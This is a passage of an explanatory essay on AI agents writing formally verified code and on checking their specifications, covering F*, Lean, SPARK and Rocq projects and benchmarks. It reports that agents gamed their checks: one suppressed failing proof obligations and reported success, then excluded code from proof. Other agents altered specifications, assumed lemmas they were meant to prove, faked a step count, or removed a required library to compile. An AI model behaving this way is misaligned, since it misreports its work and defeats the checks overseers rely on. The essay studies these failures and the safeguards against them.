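An RFC can also leave a question open, so that even a careful reader can't derive a single correct specification from it. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) gives an example from DNS, the system that translates names into internet addresses. When someone updates a group of DNS records, the server must increase the group's serial number, but the RFCs don't say by how much. After the same update with three changes, two servers added one to the number and a third added three. 3D doesn't describe server behavior like this, but descriptions of formats can be just as scattered and incomplete. To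 confirm a gap, a reader also has to check that no related RFC fills it. Ramananandro proposes that new RFCs include a formal specification of their message formats, in 3D or a similar language, so that nobody has to reconstruct it from the prose.

### Later work on generated format specifications

At the 2025 LangSec workshop, a meeting on the security of parsers, Ramananandro presented a plan for replacing old parsers automatically. In many programs, the code that checks a message is mixed with the code that acts on it. A new tool, AutoParse, uses AI to separate the two. 3DGen then writes a specification that matches the old parser's behaviour, and EverParse generates a verified replacement. AutoParse was still a work in progress, and Ramananandro's publication list contains no paper on it.

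In this plan, the old parser labels the tests instead of Wireshark. That suits a product team that wants to remove memory errors without disturbing its users. But if the old parser accepts messages that it should reject, the new one will probably accept them too, even though it is verified. Ramananandro acknowledges in the slides that an imperfect system can't reveal the right specification and that users must keep reviewing it.

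In *Exploring Zero-Shot Prompting for Generating Data Format Descriptions* (2025), Anantharaman and Varadharaju tested models on other format tools. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the names of 20 file formats and network protocols, but not the standards. The models had to describe each format with six tools and got up to three chances to fix compiler errors. They did best with Nom, a library for Rust, which has plenty of public code to learn from. No description in DFDL, an established industry language, compiled. In DaeDaLus, a more complex research language, five files compiled, but each contained only a placeholder comment. Llama 3.3 sometimes got its C code to compile by removing the parsing library it was supposed to use.

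Anantharaman and Varadharaju then ran the parsers for four formats on valid files and corrupted copies. For ARP, every parser that compiled in Kaitai Struct, a popular format language, classified all the files correctly. No parser for JPEG or for Modbus, an industrial control protocol, did so. A typical JPEG parser in Nom accepted nearly all the valid images, but only about 42% of the files it accepted were valid.

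Anantharaman and Varadharaju also tried to teach the models two unfamiliar languages. For Spicy, which is part of a network security tool, five sample descriptions helped more than the manual. Neither helped for DaeDaLus. 3DGen's agents had both a manual and examples for 3D, and they still made frequent syntax errors, averaging more than ten corrections per attempt for TCP and Ethernet. They had up to 15 rounds to fix them, compared with three in Anantharaman and Varadharaju's experiment, which may be why GPT-4 could work in a language it had hardly seen. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones should make fewer such errors. Fewer syntax errors would not have exposed the missing IPv4 constraints, because the draft that lacked them compiled and passed every test.

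## Reports from 2026: agents write the proofs, people check the specifications

When Chakraborty and colleagues tested models on F*, the models never saw the checker's error messages, and the best one solved a third of the problems from unfamiliar projects. A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with access to a computer, so it can write a file, run F* on it, read the errors and revise the file as many times as it needs to. According to the F* manual, the shift to agents writing proofs came in late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available inside tools of this kind. Access to error messages can't fully explain the shift, since PoPilot and GPT-4o had gained little from them, so the models must also have become better at using them.

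### AutoCLRS

In 2025 Swamy and his colleague Matthai Philipose discussed having AI write verified versions of the algorithms in *Introduction to Algorithms*, a standard computer science textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein (CLRS). They were then training models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on over a million lines of F* and Pulse, a language embedded in F* for verifying programs that change memory or run concurrently. The training helped, but the models were "not up to the task", and the two dropped the idea. In March 2026 Swamy reported a second attempt, using Claude Opus 4.6, in *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*.

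Swamy's first prompt was a single sentence asking the agent to pick algorithms from the book and implement them with proofs. The agent had the text of the book and a tool for submitting code to F* piece by piece. It soon wrote about 10,000 lines. After a month of occasional instructions from Swamy, the project, called AutoCLRS, had more than 100,000 lines covering 52 algorithms and data structures. Swamy wrote none of the code, including the specifications, which he very roughly estimates at 5,000 lines.

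An auditor can therefore skip about 19 lines in 20. The rest is still about as long as the seL4 kernel's specification, and judging each part requires knowing the relevant algorithm.

Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other, shows what such an audit involves. The agent's first specification guaranteed little more than that the distance from the starting point to itself was at most zero. A later version, in simplified notation, was much closer:

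```
forall v.  dist[v] <= sp_dist v
```

`dist[v]` is the program's answer for point `v`, and `sp_dist v` is the true shortest distance. Distances in this algorithm are never negative, so a program that answers 0 everywhere also satisfies this specification. The final version instead requires the two values to be equal, and separate lemmas prove that some path has length `sp_dist v` and that no path is shorter.

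Another version ended with an unnecessary loop that tested the computed distances, and the specification guaranteed a key property only if the test succeeded. Several rounds of review by other agents missed this, but Swamy noticed it. When he asked for a proof of how many steps the algorithm takes, the agent at first added one large number to the step counter at the end instead of counting each step. He gave feedback on this algorithm about a dozen times.

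Tools can do some of the auditing. Pulse originally couldn't prove that a loop finishes, so a reviewer had to judge that by reading the code. Swamy's colleague Gabriel Ebner added support for such proofs during the project, and the agents then used it for nearly every loop.

### Larger programs and a controlled test

Agents have also written software that people could use. The F* manual describes a verified garbage collector, the part of a language's runtime system that reclaims unused memory. It can replace the one in OCaml 4.14.0. Another project implements TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and exchanges data with OpenSSL, a widely used implementation. Each has over 100,000 lines of F* and Pulse. In *Proofs Promptly*, an experience report for the programming conference ICFP, Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026) cover smaller jobs, such as writing library data structures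 and moving old proofs to a new framework. They say the expert's work shrinks to describing problems in plain language, reviewing specifications and occasionally supplying a key invariant, a fact that stays true throughout a computation.

All these projects come from Swamy and his colleagues, who are reporting on their own work without a control group. *Proofs Promptly* calls itself an "anecdotal account". The reports are good evidence that agents can produce verified code on this scale when directed by people who built the language. They give no success rate and can't show how a team without such experts would do.

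*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents in Lean instead of F*. It contains rebuilt parts of 43 real software projects and 2,705 specifications that people had reviewed. Agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 finished eight and was often still writing proofs when time ran out, so its score partly reflects the time limit. There were ten projects that no agent finished, even when the agents were given the code and only had to prove it correct.

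The unproved specifications tended to come in clusters that depended on the same missing invariant. Swamy's account may be much more positive because it describes a month of work with an expert who could supply such an invariant, while the agents in *Vero* had 90 minutes alone. Even so, the *Vero* agents were proving thousands of specifications that people had given them, and the test did not include writing the right specification.

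### Sound and complete specifications

Lahiri argued in March 2026 that this is now the bottleneck. One of his examples is a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1,2,3,2,4], the user might want [1,2,3,4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1,3,4], which drops any number that occurred twice. A model will usually pick the first, but it can prove its program correct for either, so only the user can say which one is right.

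Lahiri counts any statement that a machine can check as a formal specification, which gives users a range of options. A test, such as the expected output for [1,2,3,2,4], takes the least effort. Conditions that a program checks as it runs are next, followed by specifications in languages like F* that cover all inputs. Languages like 3D go furthest because the description determines the whole program, but that program can still be the wrong one, as it was with 3DGen's IPv4 specification.

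Even simple checks by the user can help. TiCoder, which Lahiri worked on, generates several programs from a request, finds inputs on which they disagree and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. That is a large effect from a few yes-or-no questions, though the sample was small and the tasks came from benchmarks.

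For longer specifications, Lahiri proposes two measures. A specification is sound if it accepts correct behaviour and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. (This kind of soundness has nothing to do with the soundness bugs in F*.) He developed a way to estimate both in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024). Suppose a test pairs an input `i` with its correct output `o`, and write `S(i, o)` when specification `S` accepts that pair. Then:

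```
sound on this test:      S(i, o) is true
complete on this test:   S(i, o') is false for each altered output o'
```

Some problems have several correct answers, so Lahiri scores completeness as the fraction of altered outputs that the specification rejects. Neither measure requires a program, so a user can check a specification before anyone writes the code.

In one case, experts had rated a specification for finding the common elements of two arrays as "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and forbade repeats. The check showed that the empty list always satisfies it. The repaired specification requires that an element is in the result if and only if it is in both arrays.

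In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes, Lahiri and colleagues (2026) applied similar checks to specifications for Java methods. Most of the specifications came from six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and some came from two older tools. Of the 14,936 specifications that passed a verifier, 22.7% contained no statement about the method's result. Only 35.6% both accepted most correct executions and rejected most wrong outputs. When coding agents received scores from these checks as feedback, they wrote adequate specifications for more tasks, as measured on tests they had not seen.

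### Small proof-oriented tests

In April 2026 Swamy and Lahiri, in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, went back to AutoCLRS with a related method. For each algorithm, an agent wrote a small client, meaning a program that calls the algorithm on a concrete input, and tried to prove what the result would be. For insertion sort, the client is in outline:

```
let arr = [3; 2; 1]
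insertion_sort arr
assert (arr == [1; 2; 3])
```

F* has to prove the last line before the program runs, and the proof may use only the specification of `insertion_sort`, not its code. The specification guarantees that the result is sorted and is a permutation of the input. Three different numbers have six permutations, and only [1; 2; 3] is sorted, so the assertion follows. F* needs a lemma of a few lines to prove this.

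If the specification required only a sorted result of the same length, the lists [0; 0; 0] and [4; 5; 6] would also qualify. The assertion would no longer follow, so F* would reject the client. An ordinary test would miss the problem, because correct sorting code returns [1; 2; 3] however weak its specification is.

A successful proof therefore shows that the specification is complete for one input, meaning it rules out every wrong output for that input. Attempting the proof can also expose a specification that allows too few inputs, because the client has to prove that its input is allowed. People who struggle with the formal definition of a permutation can still easily confirm that [3; 2; 1] sorts to [1; 2; 3].

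The tests found gaps in the specifications of eight of the 52 algorithms. One was a hash table, which stores items in a fixed number of slots. Its insertion function returns `true` if it stores the item and `false` otherwise. The specification correctly described the table after either result but didn't restrict when insertion could fail, so a function that always returned `false` would have passed. The agent's client inserted a key into an empty three-slot table, but the agent couldn't prove that the insertion succeeded.

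The specification of Prim's algorithm had a worse gap. The algorithm finds a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The specification fixed the sizes of the output arrays and a few of their values, but it did not require the links to connect anything. Yet the catalogue of AutoCLRS that an AI review produced in March listed the proven property as "spanning tree". Swamy had warned readers to take that catalogue with a big grain of salt. After several rounds of repair, the agents could prove that for a triangle with links of weight 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm picks the two with the lowest weights.

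The agents judged the other 44 specifications precise enough. Swamy and Lahiri reviewed the tests and found them useful, but write that accepting this verdict would be hasty, since a small test may not cover every part of a specification. Agents that write both specifications and tests could also tailor one to the other, for instance by specifying sorting only for lists of three elements, though Swamy and Lahiri have not seen this happen. They suggest having separate agents write the tests and hiding the tests from the agents that write the proofs, as teachers hide tests from students in programming assignments.

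### Testing specifications at random

Proving a client correct is fairly easy in F*, where Z3 handles much of the proof. Solvers can handle fewer of the steps in Lean. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, tried proving such tests in Lean and found that it took too many resources. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026), a post on the blog of Ilya Sergey, one of the paper's authors, reports that the same budget covers dozens of tests in the language Dafny but three or four in Lean. It recommends looking for counterexamples instead of proofs.

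The method starts from the same kind of example, an input and its correct output. A program checks that the specification allows the input and accepts the output. It then makes small random changes to the output, such as adding 1 to a number or inserting an element, and checks whether the specification accepts any of the results. A sorting specification that requires only a sorted result will accept [1; 2; 4] for the input [3; 2; 1], and that one example is enough to show that it is too weak. Changing a correct output works far better than inventing a wrong one from scratch, because wrong answers usually resemble right ones.

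Sergey's group ran this on 292 specifications from VERINA and CLEVER, two published benchmarks for verified code in Lean, and found 31 that were too weak. The benchmarks' makers acknowledged the problems. One specification was for finding the last position of an element in a sorted array, or returning -1 if the element is absent. It constrained answers of zero or more and the answer -1, but allowed anything lower, so a program that always returned -2 would satisfy it. The makers had vetted these specifications as reference examples, so weak specifications are not just an AI problem.

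Random testing can refute a specification but can't establish that it is complete for even one input, whereas a small proof-oriented test can. Sergey's group reply that no method offers certainty, since the proofs also cover only the inputs someone chose. That is a good argument for random testing in Lean, but a weaker one for F*, where agents can already write the proofs. Random testing also requires a specification that can be run on concrete values, and Lahiri points out that many specifications in languages like F* contain parts that can't be run.

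Problems with several correct answers also cause trouble, because the random method would currently report a correct alternative as a fault. Quicksort's partition step, for example, may leave the smaller elements in any order. The post suggests letting users define which answers count as equivalent.

### Defects that survived the proofs

Both methods test a specification that someone has written, but the most instructive faults in a project by Tobias Philipp of the German company secunet concerned behaviour that nobody had specified. In the project, described in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), Philipp had agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for formal proof. Several defects survived even though the prover discharged all 49,280 proof obligations, about a tenth of which were for a hash map that people had written.

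One defect was in the agent's code for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Each side computes its encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. The proofs passed, and the opening exchange succeeded because it doesn't use those keys. The first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. Another was in the agent's code for FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The code packed two bits into each coefficient, which is right only for the smallest version. Official test values for the larger versions exposed the error.

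For SSH and FrodoKEM, as for most of the collection, the proofs covered only run-time errors such as overflow and reading outside an array, so they could not have revealed a wrong key. The number of discharged proof obligations is therefore a poor measure of assurance, because a program can have tens of thousands of them and still lack a specification of its main purpose.

A small proof-oriented test would have exposed the missing specification in SSH, because the absence of run-time errors doesn't determine what the key should be. But the test would have failed for correct code too, so finding the actual mistake took a correct answer from outside the project. Philipp warns that an agent writing both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both, which is a reason to take the expected results of proof-oriented tests from an independent source where one exists.

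The agents also looked for ways around the prover. Early on, one suppressed failing proof obligations with SPARK's counterpart to F*'s `assume` and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from proof. He couldn't ban that outright, because code that communicates over the network legitimately needs it, so human review remained part of the process.

Arnaud Spiwack, who has a doctorate in the field, saw similar behaviour in a smaller experiment with the proof assistant Rocq, described in *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026). Spiwack wrote the specifications for a small logic solver and left nearly all the code and proofs to an agent. The agent was good at proofs, but it sometimes altered the specifications or assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove. The central invariant took about 50 lines, and Spiwack got it wrong at first. This was considerably faster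 than writing both the program and proofs by hand, but Spiwack thinks writing only the program by hand would have been faster still.

Philipp reports a much larger time saving. Directing the agent on FrodoKEM took about six hours, while a junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable program and proof. He stresses that this is a single comparison. The proof also covered only run-time errors, which require far less specification than Spiwack's solver.

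If an agent can change a specification while working on the proof, one audit at the start isn't enough. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements apart from the proofs, so that any change to them stands out. *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits*, another chapter of the F* manual, describes a job organised this way. Experts wrote the types first, and agents then made 253 commits affecting hundreds of files, with F* checking the results against those types. After AutoCLRS, where the agents had started with the code, Swamy similarly thought it might have been better to settle the specifications first.
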